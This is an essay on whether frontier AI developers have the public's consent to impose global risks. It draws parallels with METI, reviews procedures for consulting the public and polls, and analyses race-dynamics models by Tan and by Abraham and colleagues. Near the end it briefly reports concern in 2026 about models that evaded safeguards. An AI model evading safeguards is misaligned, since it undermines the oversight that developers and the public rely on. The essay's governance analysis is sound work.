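Frontier AI has a similar gap. The five largest developers all belong to American companies, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. By approving a model, the American government could claim to accept the risk for its own citizens. Other governments could give or refuse their own consent to a hosted model, because they could block it within their borders. They could do very little about published weights or an epidemic that began somewhere else.

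### What people would agree to

Some philosophers avoid the problem of collecting consent by asking what people would agree to if they were reasonable. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The result depends heavily on whether people object *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will suffer, or *ex post*, in light of how things turn out for each person. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally took the *ex post* view.

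Suppose a new technology would improve everyone's life but give each person a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If we judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, everyone might think the risk worth taking, and then nobody could object. If we judge it *ex post*, by what actually happens to each person, the technology is forbidden, because about 8 million people would die and each would have a stronger complaint than anyone who merely missed an improvement.

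Now suppose each person's chance of dying is the same, but either all 8 billion people die or nobody does. The *ex ante* answer doesn't change. The *ex post* answer depends on how we treat a complaint that probably nobody will have. If we count it in full, we must again forbid anything that might kill someone. If we discount it because it is unlikely, it loses 99.9 percent of its weight, and risking everyone's death at once becomes easier to justify than the separate risks. Most people would think it harder to justify, since the average number of deaths is the same and the worst case leaves no survivors. Scanlon's method has this problem because it compares individual complaints one at a time, so it gives no extra weight to the loss of everybody at once.

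Hypothetical consent is also convenient for people who want to act, because they can work out alone what others would accept. Doctors rely on it when a patient is unconscious and treatment can't wait, but most of the people who would bear the risks of AI could be asked.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, you may drive in my town because I may drive in yours, and we are both better off than if nobody drove. In *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) apply Hansson's approach to medicine and ask whether the advantages and risks are fairly distributed, whether people accept the risk, and how much influence they have over it.

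How risk is distributed matters even when spreading it doesn't reduce the total harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each. The first option kills fewer people on average, 0.9 instead of 1, so someone who only adds up expected harm must choose it. Many of us would find it fairer to share the risk.

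Frontier AI currently does rather badly by Hansson's standard. A farmer in Malawi doesn't build AI models that endanger people in San Francisco, so the risks aren't reciprocal, unlike the risks drivers impose on each other. The largest financial gains go to shareholders and employees, although anyone with a phone may benefit from the product. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers share the benefits more widely by promising in advance to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits. But Hansson's approach also requires attention to people's influence over the risk, and money wouldn't give the farmer any.

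### The case for going ahead without consent

METI's supporters doubt that agreement will ever come. A reader of Centauri Dreams says that people have been discussing the question for half a century, and that if METI needs global consensus, nobody will ever do it. Another asks the critics to describe an "exit point", a condition under which they would allow a message to be sent. This is a fair demand, because insisting on consent without being able to say what would count as consent amounts to asking for a ban.

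Douglas Vakoch of METI International thinks a suitable procedure already exists. In a letter to *Nature Physics*, quoted by Centauri Dreams, he proposes that observatories judge METI by peer review, as they do other experiments that compete for telescope time. At least some people other than the sender would then have to approve a message. But reviewers are chosen for their knowledge of astronomy, which doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should accept. Independent safety testers of AI models are in the same position. They can and should identify dangers that a developer has underestimated, but they have no more authority than the developer to accept those dangers for everyone else.

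Vakoch has a better argument about who would say yes. In *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people tend to assume acting is riskier than doing nothing. Mounk answered that most people have worthwhile lives, which we shouldn't gamble for the sake of better ones. Vakoch recalled a conference where someone argued much the same, and a woman from a poorer part of the world leaned over to ask whether the speaker had really said that most people live good lives. He also said that "Please help" was one of the strongest messages when he surveyed people in many countries about what they would tell another civilisation.

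Comfortable critics of AI should take seriously that people who have never been able to afford a doctor might accept dangers that people in rich countries would refuse. That possibility is a strong reason to ask them, but it doesn't entitle an astronomer or an AI company to assume they agree. In a related doubt, raised in the METI International programme, the anthropologist John Traphagan asks whether the wish to seek out other civilisations is shared by all humans or is a product of an extroverted Western culture.

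Others defend developers by pointing out that earlier inventors didn't wait for the world's consent. If printing, electric light and the aeroplane had needed everyone's permission, we might still be without them. This is mostly true, but people could usually see the harm from those inventions and correct it before it reached everybody. The nearest precedent for a risk to the whole species is the first atomic test, in 1945. Physicists considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. One of the project's leaders, Arthur Compton, later told the writer Pearl Buck that they had resolved to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, and a few men chose it in secret. The test did spread fallout over people in New Mexico, whom nobody had warned, and Congress didn't make them eligible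 for compensation until 2025. Doctors have also operated on patients without consent in the past, but few people now cite that history as a reason to allow it.

Another defence, that users consent by using AI, holds only for some risks, such as getting bad advice from a chatbot. About seven people in eight don't use OpenAI's products, but they face the risks of a pandemic or a loss of control all the same. Even regular users have agreed only to the present model, not to the more dangerous one that their subscriptions help to pay for. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Refusing AI is likewise becoming harder as more employers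 and schools require it.

Finally, a company can argue that in a free society people don't need a mandate to do what the law permits. A baker doesn't need public approval to open a shop, and if every new business did, established firms would use the approval process to keep out competitors. This argument is strong within one country, because the legislature can forbid anything the voters won't tolerate. It is much weaker for harms that cross borders or happen before the legislature can act. Gertz also notes that the law can permit serious wrongs, as it once did slavery.

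### What developers say about their own authority

Leaders of the frontier developers rarely claim a right to decide for everyone. In a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, Sam Altman said OpenAI planned to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governing board, because if he were an outsider he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. No such election followed. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on "the bounds and defaults for AI systems", and admitted that they didn't yet know how to arrange this. They also gave their reasons for building superintelligence, but didn't propose that people decide democratically whether to build it.

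Dario Amodei of Anthropic was asked on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman. He answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation.

Elon Musk has taken both sides of the question. Gertz lists him as a signer of the 2015 statement against METI, which called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI models and said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Four months later he announced his own AI company, which is now part of SpaceX as SpaceXAI.

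These admissions do the speakers some credit, and Amodei's support for regulation could cost his company money. But admitting that nobody has agreed to a decision doesn't justify going ahead with it, just as a surgeon can't justify operating without consent by telling the patient that nobody has consented. If developers believe they lack the authority, they need to say which decisions they will hold back until someone gives it to them. Altman's board would have been a first step toward granting that authority.

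### Why a good prediction isn't enough

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that predicting what people want can't replace their participation. A developer might hope to rely on such predictions, since it can learn from the conversations of hundreds of millions of users and could have a model simulate the public's reaction to a release. The paper is about AI systems that pursue a goal without treating other people as participants, but most of its reasons apply just as well to companies. Four of its five contributors list an affiliation with Google DeepMind.

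They doubt, first, that the predictions would be accurate. A powerful new system creates situations with no precedent in the data, and people change their behaviour when they learn that someone is predicting it. A forecast that the public will accept a model might provoke a campaign against the model.

They also argue that a correct prediction wouldn't be enough. Open procedures let people contribute information that only they have, challenge a decision and demand reasons for it. People who have had no such chance may refuse to accept even a good decision, and then the cooperation it depends on breaks down. This argument is partly practical, and a developer could answer that people will accept the decision once they see the benefits. The moral part comes from Smith's comparison with a surgeon who operates without asking, and who wrongs the patient even after correctly predicting that the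 patient would have agreed.

Trivedi and colleagues add that what people want isn't fixed in advance. Someone who has relied on an AI assistant for two years may approve of the next one because the first has changed their habits, so a company that measures this approval is partly measuring its own influence. Surveys and votes have the same weakness, so it matters that people hear from someone other than the developer before they answer. Trivedi and colleagues also warn that a formal power to intervene is of little use to people without the information and skill to use it. For example, a power to reject a new model would be of little use to voters who weren't allowed to see its safety test results.

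## Ways of asking humanity

Asking eight billion people for their consent requires a procedure, and the choice of procedure affects the answer. Astronomers' post-detection protocol calls for international consultations before anyone replies to a signal, and the 2015 statement against METI calls for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends one. Hatfield and Trueblood point out that neither document explains what would count as such a consultation or discussion. They compare four ways to decide: by a team of scientists, by elected representatives, by a referendum, or by a citizens' assembly, a group picked at random to resemble the population. AI developers who wanted permission would have the same four options.

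### Four procedures compared

Scientists can decide fastest and most cheaply. Carl Sagan, Frank Drake and Linda Salzman Sagan took three weeks to design the plaques that two Pioneer spacecraft carried into space in 1972 and 1973. A committee of six took a year to put together the records aboard the Voyager probes of 1977, and NASA vetoed some of its choices. According to Hatfield and Trueblood, the designers didn't consult widely even among scientists with other views or from other countries, let alone the public. Whoever appoints such a committee can also largely determine its verdict. This is a particular danger in AI, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.

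A decision by elected representatives would cost little extra, since governments already pay for parliaments and diplomats, but agreement through the United Nations could take years. Hatfield and Trueblood consider electing a smaller group of politicians for this purpose alone. It could act faster, but it would be so little known that people might not accept its decision. Representatives also leave out people who didn't choose their government, or who chose it for reasons other than AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent of American adults trust neither major party to handle AI well, while 23 percent prefer the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Companies can lobby representatives, and governments may treat the question as a contest with their rivals.

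A referendum leaves out the fewest adults. Hatfield and Trueblood think a worldwide referendum would be hard but possible, since more than 614 million people voted in India's 2019 general election. That election took almost six weeks. Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union cost about £129 million, or just under £3 per registered voter. At that rate, a vote of the world's 5.7 billion adults would cost about £16 billion, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in six months. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the many governments that don't allow honest votes.

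The weak point of a referendum is the question, because a small group usually writes it. Hatfield and Trueblood know of only one official referendum on anything close to this subject. In 2010, campaigners in Denver needed just 3,973 signatures to make the city vote on a commission to investigate UFOs, but the voters rejected it by 82 percent to 18.

Members of a citizens' assembly have time to learn about a subject before they judge it. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people over nine months and cost more than €5 million. Hatfield and Trueblood doubt that an assembly can provide the legitimacy of mass participation, because it leaves out everyone else. The organisers must also decide which characteristics the members should share with the population. A group balanced by age and sex may still be unbalanced by religion or by trust in technology. An assembly can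 also be captured through the choice of experts and topics.

Assemblies are also too slow for emergencies, but that may not matter much. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, argues that ordinary citizens are well placed to say how much risk their society should bear, and to judge afterwards whether officials or companies behaved properly. Working out why a model has just misbehaved is a poor job for them, because it takes specialists and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act at once, within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

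Hatfield and Trueblood recommend a mixture, because experts can find the answers to some questions, while others are matters of judgement. A team of scientists from different parts of the world would run the process, with advice from polls and citizens' assemblies. Ideally, politicians who specialise in science, such as the heads of parliamentary science committees, would also take part. Hatfield and Trueblood endorse Churchill's view that scientists should be "on tap, but not on top", but their plan puts scientists close to being in charge. They would also prefer the scientists to be nominated by regions, such as the global south, rather than by individual countries. But the global south has no government or electorate, so it is unclear who would nominate them.

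### What people in Britain wanted

Hatfield and Trueblood also had the polling company Survation put the choice to 2,017 adults in the UK, from 2 to 5 September 2019. Respondents imagined that scientists had received an unambiguous message from aliens on a distant planet, and chose how humanity should determine its response:

| Who should determine the response | Share |
|---|---|
| A team of scientists | 39% |
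| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

Scientists were by far the most popular choice but fell well short of a majority, and the other three options together got 37 percent. Respondents with higher qualifications chose scientists more often (48 percent) than those with the lowest qualifications or none (34 percent), so support was strongest among the people most like the scientists. Respondents also had to choose one option, whereas when Hatfield and Trueblood asked people in person, most suggested some combination. Others proposed David Attenborough, the Queen, children or the toss of a coin.

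Survation then asked how people would vote in a planet-wide referendum on whether to reply. Fifty-six percent would vote to make contact, 13 percent would vote against it, 10 percent wouldn't vote, and 21 percent didn't know. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about four to one. In a YouGov poll four years earlier, 46 percent of Britons favoured communication and 33 percent opposed it, a ratio of less than three to two.

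The UK has under 1 percent of the world's people, so its answers can't stand in for everyone's. Hatfield and Trueblood add that September 2019 was an exceptional time for British democracy. Parliament was deadlocked over leaving the European Union, and the people they met were unhappy with both politicians and referendums, which may have made scientists a more popular choice. Respondents didn't hear the arguments about risk before they answered, and they were asked about replying to a message, not sending the first one.

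The British public was not afraid of contact, at least before hearing the arguments. Although Britain is only one country, this casts doubt on Seth Shostak's expectation that any consultation on METI would end in a ban. A reader of Centauri Dreams suspects that METI's supporters avoid discussion because they expect a ban, but they may have less to fear from a public vote than they think.

### Practitioners first, or a wider forum

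Steven Dick, formerly NASA's chief historian, says both sides of the METI debate agree that somebody should be consulted before a transmission but disagree about whom. In the METI International programme, he compares three levels of consultation. The highest is the United Nations, followed by international bodies such as the International Astronautical Federation, an association of space agencies, companies and societies. The lowest is the people who do the work, together with a board of advisers from every side of the debate. Dick thinks history shows that the lowest level is the most practical, if an established body like the Federation supports it. His model is the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on guidelines for genetic engineering.

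According to Dick, the biologists succeeded because they divided an overwhelming problem into types of experiment, each with its own risk estimate and rules. He would grade METI transmissions by signal strength, distance to the target, the number of planets there that could support life, and whether any of them shows signs of it. Only a few dozen people work on SETI and METI, so they could all meet in one room. Developers could grade AI decisions similarly, by what a model can do, whether it can act on the internet, and whether anyone will be able to withdraw it.

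However, Dick's grades don't account for what anyone who noticed the signal would do about it, because all four of his measures concern whether anyone is there to notice. The people with a transmitter could agree that a message was in the lowest class and be wrong about the response, which is the only thing that makes it dangerous. The arrangement also leaves the decision mainly to people who chose to work in the field, advised by those who cared enough to join the debate. It can make a careless sender more careful, but it doesn't get anyone else's consent.

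Billingham and Benford propose a series of international symposia at which experts and non-experts from all disciplines would discuss beacons, the chances of detection, history, law, education and the media. The participants would consider whether to leave such decisions to individuals or small groups at all, and when governments should make formal agreements. Possible hosts include the Royal Society, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the UN's committee on outer space. Billingham and Benford cite NASA's planetary protection office as a precedent, because its rules for keeping alien microbes off the Earth began as one country's precaution and became international policy.

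They also point out that nobody objects to consulting the world after a signal arrives, and they think it is even more important to consult before we have heard from anyone. This is a strong argument for asking, but it doesn't settle how to choose the non-experts. If the symposia are open to anyone, the attendees will be people with the time, the money and a prior interest.

Dick's plan could start within months and produce rules that let the weakest transmissions go ahead. Billingham and Benford would stop all transmissions until an international consensus emerges, and there was still none 15 years later, which suggests how long that could take. The two plans would work better together. Practitioners are the right people to sort transmissions, or AI models, into classes by what each could do. A wider forum could then decide which classes need its permission, without having to consider every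 case.

### Dialogues and assemblies on AI

Governments have recently set up something like the highest of Dick's levels for AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a UN resolution of August 2025 that created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. They discussed unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and cooperation between countries. Turnout was high for a new institution, but delegates can't approve or reject a particular model in two days of discussion.

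Ordinary citizens do not yet have a formal place in this process. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants citizens' deliberation to be central to it, and was still submitting recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of July. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, but it would begin with climate change.

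Smaller assemblies have met in Switzerland and Scotland. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland took part in an assembly that produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 people, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day event in Edinburgh, and the resulting report advised the Scottish and UK governments. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls the event a "stakeholder assembly", meaning that the participants represented interested groups and were not a random sample of the public. Neither assembly has authority over a developer in California.

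*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, calls for a global assembly, independent of developers and governments, to set the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators examine their systems much as employees can. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators can't reassure a company's competitors or a rival government if the company engages them and writes the risk limits they apply. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens from many countries would have less reason to favour any company or government. But it couldn't enforce its decision, so it would depend on companies and governments having agreed beforehand to respect it.

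### Public input into models' rules

Developers have consulted the public mostly about how their models should behave. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, reviews these efforts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*:

- In 2022 Meta held online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in its virtual-reality service. In 2023 and 2024 it held two more on generative AI, each with over 1,000 people, about matters such as how openly chatbots should disclose what they are and how long to keep users' data.
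- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model to follow them. In some areas it was less biased than a model trained on the company's own principles.
- Also in 2023, OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to try out ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support.
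- In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it.

At least one of these exercises had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights to their rules, which it credited to the experiment with the 1,000 Americans. But Landemore says a small internal team wrote the new rules that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts but not from the public. None of the exercises asked whether the company should train or release a more capable model.

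Landemore wants developers to ask much bigger questions, including what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Because time may be short, she would start with the companies' chatbots, which could interview hundreds of millions of people in a week and produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions with each other and, if time allowed, citizens' assemblies and referendums would revise or replace it.

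She acknowledges the weaknesses. Users of chatbots aren't a fair sample of humanity. When *The Economist* compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries, some models were more secular or more individualistic than any society on Earth, so a model that summarises the world's opinions may change them. She answers that the first democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without starting again. That is a fair answer for rules that people can amend, but it is less reassuring for a decision that nobody can undo, because the people left out at first could not correct it later. The companies would also control how people are asked whether the companies should slow down.

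### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

One public campaign has made popular support a condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and right.

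Under these conditions, scientists would judge whether the technology is safe, and the public would decide whether to have it. The signatories also said what would end the ban, which critics of METI have often failed to do. But they didn't give a figure for "strong" or say which public they meant, so a developer and a campaigner could disagree about whether the same poll met the condition.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll that accompanied the Statement. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 2,000 American adults read short explanations of the key terms and answered questions about benefits and risks. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as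 possible. Like the British respondents who wanted scientists to reply to aliens, the Americans put international scientific organisations first when asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies a very close second.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, says that no developer had been asking humanity "if this is OK", and that his institute had. He was right about the developers, but the institute had asked only Americans and had its own view of what the answer should be.

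Polls from 2026 indicate that many people will accept a pause in AI development when it is the only remedy offered, but prefer a milder one when they have the choice. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), about two-thirds of American voters supported a bill in Congress that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for the pace of development. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

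Other results are steadier. Labow reports that 64 percent of 2,140 American adults thought AI was developing too fast, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it too slow. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These results show neither strong public buy-in nor a clear demand to stop, and *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) observes that polls give only a broad idea of what people think of particular proposals.

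These polls don't seem to have decided anything at a frontier developer. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace. According to Landemore and Tang, this followed months of concern about models that evaded safeguards, researchers who resigned, and employees who asked for an international slowdown. Public opinion may have added to the pressure, but the companies had not asked the public and remained free to choose the pace themselves.

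### Signs of a sham consultation

A consultation is probably a sham if it comes after the organisers have committed themselves. A developer that has already trained a model and promised it to customers will find it very expensive to accept a refusal. If the danger lies in training the model, organisers need to ask people before training starts. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* raises a problem with asking very early. A world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s might have called air pollution urgent and climate change a matter for the distant future, and governments could have quoted that verdict for decades. The remedy is to ask again when the facts change.

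Another sign is that people are asked only about details. In 2008 the organisers of "A Message From Earth" let users of Bebo, a social network, vote on what to send to the planet Gliese 581 c. About half a million of its 12 million users took part, which Hatfield and Trueblood consider a step towards wider consultation. But the organisers had already decided to send a message, and the users chose only its contents. AI developers have done something similar when they asked the public how a chatbot should behave but decided for themselves whether to build its successor. Questions about behaviour are worth asking, as long as nobody presents the answers as consent to building the model.

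The clearest sign that a consultation isn't a real request for permission is that no answer would stop the act. Before anyone votes, a developer can publish the result that would make it hold back. It can also have someone independent write the question and count the answers. If it won't name such a result, it is only researching public opinion. Critics who demand a consultation should likewise publish the result that would satisfy them.

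## When a group says it cannot wait for permission

A developer may agree that it should ask the public but say it has no time, because a less careful rival will go ahead while it waits. This argument makes little sense for messages to the stars, since sending a careful message doesn't prevent anyone from sending a careless one. But many safety-minded people use it to justify building AI systems they think are dangerous. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes a 2024 version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever, so any agreement to hold back would be too tempting to break.

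### Two rivals

Suppose two rivals can each deploy a powerful AI system. Whoever deploys first, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the leader gains 100 and the follower gains 10. The expected values are:

- Leading: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120.
- Following: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192.
- Neither deploys: 0.

Both rivals expect to lose if anyone deploys, but leading is still better than following by 72. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change this gap, because both rivals suffer it whoever leads. With a loss of 10,000 from the catastrophe, leading would be worth −1,920 and following −1,992, which is still a gap of 72. So a group that is sure its rival will deploy should try to deploy first, however terrible the catastrophe.

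The argument is stronger for a group that thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 15 percent and its rival's at 20. Leading is now worth −65, which is 127 better than following. If the loss from a catastrophe is *D*, the gap is 77 + 0.05*D*, which is 577 when *D* is 10,000. The people most afraid of AI therefore have the strongest reason to build it first, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Both rivals may believe they are the safer one, but they can't both be right, and because of the unilateralist's curse, the group that acts has probably overrated its own safety.

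So far, this assumes that somebody will deploy. A group deciding whether to race must also consider that its rival might hold back. If both race and each is equally likely to win, each can expect −156. In the original example, the group's choices are worth:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Group holds back | 0 | −192 |
| Group races | −120 | −156 |

The group should race if its rival will race and hold back if its rival will hold back. If *r* is the probability that the rival races, racing is worth −120 − 36*r* and holding back is worth −192*r*, so racing is better only when *r* is above about 77 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, is 10,000, the group needs to be more than 98 percent sure. *D* is irrelevant to the choice only if the group is already certain what its rival will do. Otherwise, a larger *D* means the group needs stronger evidence that its rival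 will race. A group that estimates its own risk of causing a catastrophe at 15 percent and its rival's at 20 needs less evidence, but the probability it needs still rises from 51 to 83 percent as *D* rises to 10,000.

In what game theorists call a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each will chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the AI race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the risk is high enough. If winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe would cause a loss of *D*, and the chance of catastrophe is *q*, then racing against a rival who has stopped is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is about 9 percent if the catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning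 is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so on these assumptions each should prefer to stop if the others would.

One reader of the essay objects that a leader who expects AI to save him from dying of old age may value winning as much as he fears catastrophe. The threshold would then be 50 percent. That preference might well explain why he would race, but it would hardly justify the risk to everyone else.

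### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops the race argument into a full model. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do. The payoffs to the leader (*L*) and the follower (*F*) are

*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

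where *V* is the value of AGI, *S* is the follower's share of it, *π* is the probability that the system is safe, and *I* is what the leader invests. Time spent on safety research raises *π*, with diminishing returns, so haste makes a catastrophe more likely.

*D* cancels out when the payoffs from leading and following are compared, so a country prefers leading as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But the leader expects a net gain from deploying only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because a country in it deploys despite expecting a net loss.

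For example, suppose *π* is 0.8, *D* is 1,000, *I* is 20, and the winner takes everything, so *S* is zero. A country will race for any prize above 25, but deployment is worthwhile for it only above 275. If *D* doubles, the threshold for deployment rises to 525 while the threshold for racing stays at 25, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region. Tan adds that a planner who counted both countries' losses would wait for a prize of 525 even at the original *D*, but that figure still leaves out the losses of people who live elsewhere.

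Tan's first remedy is liability. A developer would deposit money before deploying a system and lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. He calculates that the penalty must be 2*D* to make the leader as cautious as the planner, but his equation charges it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Because the developer would lose the deposit after any uncertified deployment, the deposit could be smaller, 400 instead of 2,000 in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but even a smaller sum would deter some deployments, and he thinks the method would work best for disasters that people survive.

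The other remedy is to share the prize, as the windfall clause would. With the same numbers, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets about 48 percent of the prize. In the two-rival example, if the leader gained 60 and the follower 50, a group would need to be 97 percent sure that its rival would race before racing made sense, instead of 77 percent. But the follower has to believe that the leader will share, and if the winner gains the total dominance that Tan assumes, nobody could make it share.

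Tan also expects that inspections would slow the race early on but could set off a sprint near the end, when a country learns that its rival is about to finish. He thinks a limited disaster would do little to slow the race, because it would raise both sides' estimates of *D* and the two increases would cancel out. This prediction is too strong if the rivals are unsure of each other, because a higher *D* would then give each a reason to wait. After a summer of alarming incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. This counts only a little against Tan, because calling for a slower pace is easier than slowing down.

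Tan's results depend heavily on the winner taking everything. That hasn't happened in AI so far. Several companies sell comparable models, and open models follow within months. But Tan is writing about a future system that could improve itself and dominate every rival, and we can't tell from today's markets whether that would happen. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should become resilient enough not to need to win an all-out race. In Tan's terms, this would raise *S* without depending on the winner's generosity.

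### When restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result with a simpler model. Each of two countries chooses to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that gets there first gains *A* and the other gains *B*. If either of them accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than one half. Mutual restraint is stable if

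*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If *A* is 100, *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.2, that gain is 27. A shared loss *c* of 200, the expected loss in the two-rival example, is far larger, so neither country would want to accelerate first. But mutual racing is also stable, because once one country has accelerated, both will suffer *c* anyway, and the other can improve its chance of winning only by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint requires both countries to recognise the danger and be able to check what the other is doing.

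Restraint in this model means slower development, and somebody always builds AGI eventually. The result therefore doesn't show that a complete halt would last. When the countries choose repeatedly over several years, restraint is also easier if careful development brings more benefits in the meantime. It may not do so for companies, which win customers by releasing better models sooner.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already racing. But it is disputed whether a rival would continue if others stopped. There is evidence on both sides. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the frontier employees' appeal to the American government, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants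 to pace development. A developer that says it must race should say how sure it is that its rivals would refuse to stop, and why.

### Whether careful people should stay

Anthropic's founders had a further reason for joining the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that if careful people don't build AI, humanity either loses its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety. Even so, Amodei now thinks that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

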